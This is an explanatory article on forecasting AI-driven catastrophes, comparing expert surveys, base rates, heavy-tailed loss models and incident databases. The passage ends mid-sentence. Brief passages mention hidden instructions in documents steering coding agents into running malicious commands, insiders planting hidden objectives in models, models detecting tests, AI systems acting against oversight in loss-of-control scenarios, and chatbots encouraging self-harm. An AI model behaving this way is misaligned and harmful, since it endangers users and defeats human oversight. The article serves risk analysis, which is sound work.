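# Forecasting AI-Driven Catastrophes and How Deployment Choices Change the Risk

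## What is being forecast

Forecasting AI-driven catastrophes means estimating which very large harms artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about, how likely each one is by some date, and how bad it would be. An AI-driven catastrophe is an event that causes very large harm and would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without an AI system's action, failure or help. The definition therefore includes catastrophes that people cause with AI's help, such as by releasing a virus that a chatbot helped them design.

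Almost no AI-driven catastrophes have happened yet, so forecasters lack the kind of long record that insurers use to price house fires. They have to work from near misses, analogies with older technologies, laboratory tests and people's judgement, none of which is a good substitute for that record. Many people still need the estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) names insurers who must price extreme losses, governments that may end up paying for them, and AI companies with their own legal and financial exposure.

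### From a capability to a risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of floods, earthquakes and other disasters. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an online guide from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets that the hazard can reach, and vulnerability means whatever makes them easier to harm. Risk is the likelihood of loss over a given period, and it depends on all three. For example, a river that floods an empty plain is a hazard without exposure, so it harms no one.

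With AI, the hazard is a dangerous capability or a tendency to fail. The big difference from a flood is that people decide where the hazard goes. They do this by deploying an AI system, which means putting it to use, inside or outside a laboratory, for a given task with given access and powers.

The same language model can pose different risks depending on how it is deployed. In an invented example, a model misreads a number once in every ten thousand tries. When it drafts emails for an office, a draft occasionally contains a wrong figure, and either the sender notices or a puzzled colleague writes back. When it runs a town's water plant and resets the chlorine dose every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 settings a year, and about ten of them rest on a misread number. Whether anyone falls ill depends on things outside the model, such as how many people drink the water and whether a separate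 sensor blocks absurd doses. If the sensor catches 99 in 100 bad settings, whatever their size or cause, one gets through about every ten years. Without the sensor, about ten get through every year.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". On its account, harm depends on how a model's capabilities combine with what people try to do with it and how weak the target is. A higher score on a test of hacking skill therefore doesn't show how much more damage hackers will do. Medicine provides a real case similar to the water plant example. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that the same technology carries different stakes in different medical uses. It observes that general-purpose chatbots save clinicians paperwork, a job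 that suits them, but that reportedly one in four chatbot conversations touches on health or wellness, where a false answer can injure someone.

A scenario is a described course of events from a cause to a harm, with or without a probability attached. Carpenter and colleagues reprint one from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. In the reprinted passage, insurers are not asked how likely the bomb is. PreventionWeb calls the impact of a single scenario deterministic risk. Probabilistic risk covers all possible scenarios, with the likelihood and impact of each, which would be hard to do for AI.

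A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen within a stated period. A conditional forecast gives that probability if some condition is met, such as rapid AI progress. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening if AI progress is rapid and a 0.5% chance if it is not, and that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The overall forecast is then 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or about 1.6%. Anyone who repeats the 4% without its condition makes the risk look about two and a half times as large as the forecaster thinks it is.

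Conditional forecasts can also show where a disagreement lies. The United Nations panel cites a large forecasting exercise on the American economy, in which the median economist expected productivity growth of about 1.2% a year by 2030, and 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between experts who assumed the same AI progress but disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. Nobody has established that catastrophe forecasts follow the same pattern. If they do, agreeing on how fast AI will improve would leave most of the disagreement about catastrophes unresolved.

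### The main kinds of catastrophe

In a catastrophic cyberattack, criminals or a state use AI to break into the computers that run power grids, hospitals or payment systems in many places at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and attackers with state links were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

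An engineered disease is one that someone deliberately makes or alters. In the scenario being forecast, AI supplies expertise that used to take years in a laboratory to acquire. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a 2025 OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. A novice would still have to obtain equipment and materials and carry out the steps by hand, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle this is.

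Critical systems can also fail without an attacker, when the AI that runs or advises a power grid, bank or hospital network goes wrong. A single failure is usually an accident, but a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, supplier or input, could be catastrophic.

Military escalation means that AI used in early warning, targeting or planning turns a crisis into a war, or a small war into a large one. The worst case is a nuclear exchange. Escalation could start with a false alarm, or with each side's systems reacting before commanders have time to talk.

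Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require a capable system, a tendency to use its capabilities against oversight, and a deployment in which the system has the access it needs or can gain it. Capability and deployment are not fully separate conditions, since a system good enough at hacking might widen its own access. Some experts think the outcome could be human extinction, and others find loss of control itself implausible.

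Extreme concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain or keep control of one or more countries, and nobody can remove the group. The inputs to AI are already concentrated. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and another 15% is in China. Some researchers worry that a group could gain control through tampering, in which an insider plants a hidden objective in a model that many institutions rely on.

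These kinds of catastrophe overlap. A cyberattack that disables a missile-warning system and starts a war belongs to two of them, and a forecaster who estimates each kind separately and adds the results will count it twice. The research also covers some kinds more than others. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, limit their review of risk modelling to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and parts of the loss-of-control problem, so it is less useful for forecasting escalation or a seizure of power.

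### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted events

Uncertainty is easiest to deal with when the odds are known. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new medicine that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is. Nobody can predict which patients will suffer it, but enough people take the drug for statisticians to estimate how often it occurs.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a worse position, in which people can name an event but have no sound basis for giving it a probability. The first large attack with an AI-designed virus roughly fits this description. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for a still worse position, in which nobody has thought of some of the events that matter. A careful person in the 1890s, asked about the dangers of the motor car, might have listed collisions and bolting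 horses but would hardly have thought of lead in the blood of city children.

A simple model from insurance, which Carpenter and colleagues borrow, makes the difference exact. The total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to then and each Z is the loss from one of them. The catastrophes arrive at random, at a steady average rate. With known odds, an analyst can fill in both the rate and the spread of losses: one event every fifty years on average, at an average loss of $100 billion, gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Under Knight's uncertainty the analyst can describe the event and perhaps cost it, but has no defensible rate. Under radical uncertainty some of the Zs belong to events that nobody has described, so there is no saying even what sort of loss to measure.

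A risk estimate built from a list of events can be too low, because every list leaves something out, or too high, because people may assign a vivid story too much probability. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into the unimagined, the imagined and the observed, and they want scenario writers to keep moving events out of the first group. They also expect that working through each story in detail will reduce some inflated fears. A forecaster should say which events an estimate covers.

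### AI in late 2026

AI systems increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An AI agent plans and takes steps towards a goal using whatever tools it has. The United Nations panel describes agents that browse the web, run code and operate entire computers, with less and less human oversight. The length of the software tasks that leading agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and by late 2026 the best agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI companies reportedly use AI to write three quarters of their own new code.

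Use has spread just as fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company and announces agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, a step from drafting an email toward running a water plant. Attackers can also target agents with live access. In tests that the United Nations panel cites, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

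The leading laboratories hold AI models stronger than any they have released. In spring 2026, advanced preview models found previously unknown flaws across the major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, though specialists regard that operating system as among the most secure. The developers gave only selected organisations access to these models. According to the United Nations panel, companies set the risk thresholds for such decisions themselves, without outside verification. This makes forecasting much harder, because anyone who judges AI by the products on sale is judging an earlier state of the technology. The laboratories' own tests are also losing some of their value, because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.

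Both international panels call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for good evidence, it may arrive after the harm, or after AI has become too embedded to withdraw easily.

### The order of the work

A forecaster first defines the event by specifying what would count, how much harm it would have to do, and by when. The forecaster then looks for comparable cases in the historical record and, where there are too few, asks experts and experienced forecasters for probabilities. For the more serious possible events, an analyst can break one pathway into steps, from the first cause to the harm, and estimate the probability of each step.

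The next step is to consider deployment, because the same pathway can differ greatly depending on what the system can access and how much it may do without asking a person. These differences are largest in weapons, finance, infrastructure and AI research. Scenarios then test the estimates and reveal events that the earlier steps missed. After that, the question is whether decisions made before AI is established in those fields offer a real chance to reduce the risk. The last step is to decide how far to deploy a given system.

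## Stating the event precisely

In 2026 two research teams published estimates of how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and the estimates appear to conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. The experts' answers about timing imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

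*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about a much graver outcome: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things without a price, such as democracy. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. The specialists estimated separately how likely each of 24 risks was to cause such an outcome within five years, and for 18 of them the average answer was at least 10%. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 85%. The graver outcome therefore seems more than five times as likely as the milder one, despite having slightly less time to happen.

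Differences between the questions can explain much of a gap like this. A question writer has to decide how large the harm must be, what kinds of harm count, what makes the event AI-driven, when the period ends and what pace of AI progress to assume. Each choice changes the estimate, and several also change which risks rank highest.

### The size and kind of harm

LEAP's experts also considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at its start, or over 800 million, within five years. The median expert gives this a 1% chance of happening by 2050 if AI progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. The death threshold is about 16 million times higher than in the 50-death question, yet the estimate falls only from 62% to between 1% and 5%. Almost all the expected deaths therefore come from the larger, less likely event. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to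 eight million expected deaths, while a 62% chance of 50 deaths, the minimum in the other question, amounts to 31.

Under both questions, an event can qualify by reaching either a death threshold or the same $100 billion threshold, but the easier route differs. American regulators value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, the 50 deaths in LEAP's question come to well below $1 billion, so deaths are the easier way to qualify. One airliner crash would be enough, and the $100 billion threshold hardly matters. The million deaths in the Delphi study's question come to more than $10 trillion, so money is the easier way to qualify, and a specialist could expect a catastrophe in which nobody dies.

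Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. This left a gap in the scale between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" losses, which start at $100 billion. One of the specialists asked where a $50 billion loss belongs.

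Their scale covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms. The catastrophic level includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If the scale left out such intangible harms, concentration of power could hardly have scored 18%, since it need not kill anyone or destroy any property.

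LEAP's questions about deaths and damage would not cover a spread of authoritarian rule. The panel asked separately how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that grades countries' democracy, will class as authoritarian in 2040. Anyone can check the answer. China and Russia are in that class now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them.

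### What makes a harm AI-driven

The definition of an AI-driven catastrophe requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if AI had not acted, failed or helped. People who agree on what happened can still disagree about the alternative. A Delphi specialist gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and sometimes die waiting. It is unclear how many of those deaths the formula caused if the alternative was an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Another specialist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would reach the $100 billion threshold, even in a future that turned out well for almost everyone.

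Cybercrime shows how much depends on the rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that level would pass the $100 billion threshold without any increase from AI. Some of the Delphi specialists plainly reasoned this way, writing that cyberattacks or scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, one-fifth of the five-year threshold.

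The LEAP forecasts allow a stricter count. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If it is rapid, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. Interpolating linearly for the missing years gives a total for 2026 to 2030 of about $171 billion in the slow case and $242 billion in the rapid one. Both totals qualify as a catastrophe if all cybercrime counts, but the roughly $70 billion that rapid progress adds would not qualify by itself. Global losses would be higher under either rule, since the FBI receives reports of only some of them. If the question requires a single event, these losses might not count at all.

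War raises a similar problem. One Delphi specialist estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. If battlefield deaths count and even a small fraction of those casualties were fatal, the toll has already passed LEAP's 50-death threshold several times over. The panelists presumably excluded such deaths or did not regard years of fighting as one event.

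The difficulty will grow as AI writes more software, because a rule that counts any event involving AI would eventually include almost every software failure. Some LEAP forecasters argued that it is becoming hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve AI, while others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial on their own. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, and attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, that share is roughly 30%.

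Part of this disagreement is about how much danger AI adds, and part may only be about the label. In its summary, the institute calls the larger catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A pandemic that spreads faster because an AI system gave a health ministry bad advice fits the second description much better than the first.

### The deadline and the pace of progress

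The LEAP panel's 62% is the probability that the event happens by the end of 2050. Assuming it happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these by 62% gives 31% by 2035 and about 15% by 2031. The superforecasters' equivalents are 35% and about 18%. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians may not match any one person's view. A forecast needs to include its date, because the same beliefs can be accurately reported as about 15% or as 62% depending on the date chosen.

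The definition of the harm can also include a time limit. For the larger catastrophe, the deaths must fall within five years, which excludes a collapse that unfolds over twenty years. A forecaster needs to know whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10%. Around 60 million people die each year from all causes, so between 3% and 4% of those alive at the start of any five-year period are dead by the end of it.

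The assumed pace of AI progress makes the largest difference of all in the near term. These are the median expert's probabilities for a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

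In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In a fuller version of the slow scenario, from a 2025 wave of the panel, by the end of 2030 AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that this was already very fast progress, and that a survey with no option for near-stagnation could push answers upwards. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so slower futures would fall under "slow", and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

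The objection is weaker now because the best agents already often finish day-long software tasks, four years before the scenario's date. The 0.08% is instead likely to mislead for the opposite reason, since it was forecast for a world in which AI was less capable, at least in software, than it already is.

It is harder to say how much weight the rapid column deserves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The system had to outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039, even though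 the milestone leaves out physical work, so on these figures the rapid scenario is unlikely by 2030.

But the panel may be underestimating AI progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. A preview of an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

An earlier attempt to measure the odds of rapid progress went wrong only because of its wording. LEAP asked people to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Its report then presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. As Bouchard noted, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report.

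### Why the two surveys disagree

The main differences between the two questions are these:

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | AI experts, superforecasters, the public | AI risk specialists, each rating only their own fields |
| Smallest harm that counts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm |
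| What they judged | One event | All harm from each of 24 risks |
| Period | To the end of 2050, with separate answers on timing | September 2025 to September 2030 |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |

For each risk, the Delphi specialists spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Without new safeguards, they gave catastrophe an average chance of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems able to deceive, hack, design weapons or spread copies of themselves, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With safeguards, both fell to 12%. Five of the 24 risks remained above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The safeguards were not described any further, so the specialists may have had very different measures in mind.

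The 85% assumes that the 18 risks are independent, so the chance that none of them happens is 0.9^18, or 15%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures this way. They never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the outcomes are probably correlated. But even if the correlation were so strong that the smaller risks came true only if the largest one did, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%. That is still above the LEAP panel's 15% for a milder event, so correlation cannot fully explain the difference between the two estimates.

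The remaining gap most likely exists because the Delphi study counts harms that LEAP's question leaves out. A surveillance state counts even if it causes no deaths or financial damage, and so does fraud that accumulates over five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the study's threshold as "an event", which hides this difference. Nobody can subtract these harms from the results, because each specialist gave one figure per risk covering all kinds of harm.

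The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers, which scored 16.6%, causes harm mostly by making other risks worse. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race leads to a hasty release and the release leads to a huge cyberattack, the same catastrophe can raise the scores of three categories.

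Splitting a risk into many questions can inflate the total even when the questions don't overlap. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 15% chance of some AI catastrophe within five years, spread evenly over 24 independent risks. The consistent answer to each question is about 0.7%. Someone distributing 100 points among five boxes is more likely to write 2 or 5, and at 5% each the 24 answers would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. The answer format can also greatly change estimates of small probabilities. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

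Averaging adds to the effect. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is almost 16%. Saeri and colleagues used means, and report that the specialists disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level.

Some of the gap must also come from who answered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier project with 22 participants, concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, which defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Careful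 wording cannot remove a disagreement like that, but it does show that the groups weren't just using different definitions.

The wording of the event also affects how risks rank. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the 50-death event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The Delphi specialists rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe risks. A train crash or a failed power grid can kill 50 people, but killing a million usually takes something closer to a weapon. Concentration of power and false information rank high largely because the Delphi ranking includes intangible harms.

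Even within the Delphi study, the order of the risks depends on the measure. The top five have the highest average severity, but their averages differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's missed the top five, even though their chance of catastrophe was about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information. The order also changes if safeguards are assumed, with competition between developers dropping to 7% and environmental harm, at 12%, level with weapons and cyberattacks.

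### A question that can be resolved

"Will AI cause a catastrophe in the next few years?" is a bad question, because two people who agree about everything that will happen could answer 5% and 95%. A better version is:

> Will a single accident, attack or failure that begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $100 billion in direct losses (in 2026 dollars) within one year of starting? The event counts only if it would have done less than half as much harm without an AI system's action, failure or help.

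If a life is valued at $10 million, the two thresholds are now roughly equal. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as the same people with the ordinary software and expertise available to them. Three judges, named in advance, could use published investigations to decide by majority vote at the end of 2033, and answer "no" if the evidence is too weak. Governments may keep the details of a cyberattack or a military failure secret, so the forecast covers only catastrophes that the judges can confirm, and its probability will be somewhat lower than the probability that a catastrophe happens.

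Forecasters can account for the pace of AI progress by answering the question twice, once unconditionally and once assuming a condition that is just as easy to check. The condition might be that by the end of 2028 an AI system can complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person a month.

Under these rules, an airliner crash that kills 200 people does not count, and neither do five years of AI-assisted scams. A $150 billion attack on payment systems counts if the judges find that the attackers could not have done half the damage with older tools. A bloodless seizure of power would not count, so it needs a separate question, such as LEAP's question about the number of authoritarian states.

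## Using the historical record

Forecasters usually start by picking a set of past cases that seem comparable, known as the reference class, and working out how often the event happened among them, which is the base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of an insurer who estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. They suggest this estimate might shift by 20% depending on the data. Estimates for AI-driven catastrophes can shift by far more, because nobody knows which past events are comparable.

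### Choosing the reference class

Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for twenty years, used Greece's possible exit from the euro to illustrate the problem. No country had ever left the currency, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each of which has its own base rate.

Earlier cyberattacks and software failures are the obvious reference class for estimating the chance that a single such event, with or without AI's help, will do at least $100 billion in damage within the next five years. None has come close to that amount in the roughly thirty years since businesses moved onto the internet. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, at about $10 billion, which makes it one of the costliest so far. The base rate is therefore zero, but hardly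 anyone would use that as their forecast.

Another forecaster might look at nuclear power instead, thinking the important feature is experts losing control of a complicated and dangerous technology. By government estimates, Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost more than $100 billion. Two such accidents in about seventy years imply a 2.9% chance of another each year, or 13% over five years.

Neither reference class is clearly better. The cyber record has the right mechanism, but people did nearly all the hacking in it. The nuclear record has disasters of the right size, but a meltdown at one reactor doesn't make identical reactors melt down at the same time, while a flaw in popular software can disable every copy at once. The unit of counting is also debatable. The two nuclear accidents happened over about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and nobody knows how many reactors an AI model running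 in a million offices is equivalent to. A sensible precaution is to choose several classes before calculating any estimates, and to report the full range of results.

### What a quiet record proves

A record with no catastrophes still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. If the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. For 50 years, solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 5.8%, so the record shows, at 95% confidence, only that the yearly rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives roughly the same limit. This shortcut is called the "rule of three", and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

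This limit is weak because at 6% a year the world would have three catastrophes in 50 years on average, and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of having none. Thirty years without a $100 billion cyber event limit the rate to about 10% a year, which still allows a nearly 40% chance of at least one over five years. Capable AI agents have existed for perhaps three years, so the exact formula gives a limit of 63% a year for them, which is too high to be useful. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without an event.

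The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes every few months.

Even a very long record of survival is weak evidence that the risk of human extinction is low. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States. The analysis argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without destroying planets or stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. They repaired the argument, but the collider had been running for five years by then.

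### Heavy tails

Severity needs a forecast of its own. In many kinds of disaster a few extreme events make up much of the total loss, a pattern that statisticians call a heavy tail. A common way to describe it is a power law:

P(loss exceeds x) = (x_min / x)^a

Here x_min is the smallest loss the formula covers, and the exponent a determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. A loss above $100 billion is 100 times less likely than one above $1 billion if a is 1, but only ten times less likely if a is 0.5.

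When a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. With a = 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds the same amount to the average, and the steps never end. With a below 1, each step adds more than the one before. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected published estimates of the exponent, which give the following comparison:

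| Type of loss | Exponent a | How many times rarer a $100 billion loss is than a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 |
| Bank losses from fraud, errors and failed systems | 0.7–1.2 | 5–16 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 | 4–32 |

No real loss can be infinite, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang reply that these models often fit the data best, and that imposing a maximum can give misleading results. The average loss depends heavily on the maximum chosen. With a = 0.65, the average loss from an event of at least $1 billion is about $30 billion if losses are capped at $1 trillion, and about $70 billion if they are capped at $10 trillion. An insurer who multiplies the yearly rate of catastrophes by their average loss is therefore relying mostly on a guess about the worst case. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related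 Events* (2022) found a mean loss around 160 times the median, so the typical cyber loss is a very poor guide to the average.

The exponents give a better answer to the $100 billion question than a base rate of zero does. Suppose that cyber events costing at least $10 billion happen once every thirty years, which is the observed rate if NotPetya is the only one so far. The cyber exponents then imply a 3% to 4% chance of a $100 billion event within five years. A forecaster who thinks such failures behave more like bank losses would get 1% to 3%. Including the estimate from the nuclear count, the range is 1% to 13%. The cyber and bank figures are less reliable than they look, because the once-in-thirty-years rate is based on a single event.

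Terrorism provides a much larger record. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to test whether 9/11 was a freak event. They removed 9/11, fitted several curves to the deadliest of the remaining attacks, and repeated this on many random resamples. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that deadly in the period. The range is wide partly because they could not tell from the data whether the tail followed a power law or one of two other curves that thin out faster. 9/11 killed nearly six times as many people as any other attack in the database, so anyone in 2000 who treated the worst attack to date as the worst possible would have been badly wrong. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, a name they take from the writer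 Nassim Taleb.

White (2013), in a *Discussion* of the paper, doubted that long historical trends are informative about rare events that depend on human decisions. Clauset and Woodard (2014) replied in their *Rejoinder* that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a regular pattern, despite the chance circumstances of each conflict. They thought this regularity suggests that small attacks can help predict large ones. Their argument depends on thousands of events that follow one pattern, and nobody has shown that AI failures do.

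### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Editors review each submission, and most of the evidence comes from journalists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. It finds far more, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. The OECD (2025) points out that incidents have nevertheless fallen as a share of all AI news.

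Most of the entries fall far short of a catastrophe. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, including 27 cases of scams and impersonation, 25 of political manipulation, 19 of fabricated citations and similar errors, and 11 involving AI agents or cyberattacks. One cluster came from Kosovo because Atherton had searched the local press there and worked backwards. He warns readers not to treat the clusters as measures of how often harms occur. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that one entry can also represent a single injury or thousands, and gradual harms may never produce an entry.

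Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, distinguish three things that a raw incident count combines: how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. They tried to separate these for American chatbot users who talk about suicide or self-harm. Such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%. Each conversation was therefore probably becoming safer, although matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same period, from two to 12, which could suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The calculation assumes that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's,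 and the researchers' modeling puts only a 59% chance on exposure having risen while harm per conversation fell.

Researchers could not establish a trend for cyberattacks, because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. This missing data makes catastrophes harder to forecast.

Even a perfect count of small harms would predict large ones poorly, because their causes differ. A rise in fake court citations has little bearing on whether a power grid will fail. Also, if losses have a heavy tail, most of the total comes from a few huge events that a short record probably doesn't contain. Severity scores help only a little, because fitting a power law requires actual losses rather than ranks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so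 uncertain*, adds that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would be based on present AI systems, though the concern is about future ones.

Smaller disasters can provide evidence against a forecast of larger ones. Suppose an analyst claims that AI-driven cyberattacks costing at least $100 billion will happen once every 20 years, and that their losses follow a power law with a = 0.65. The same model implies an attack costing at least $1 billion about once a year. If five years pass without one, that is evidence against the forecast. Ord and colleagues recommend this check for any theory that also makes predictions about smaller disasters.

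### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

The main argument of *Probing the Improbable* is about very low estimates. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

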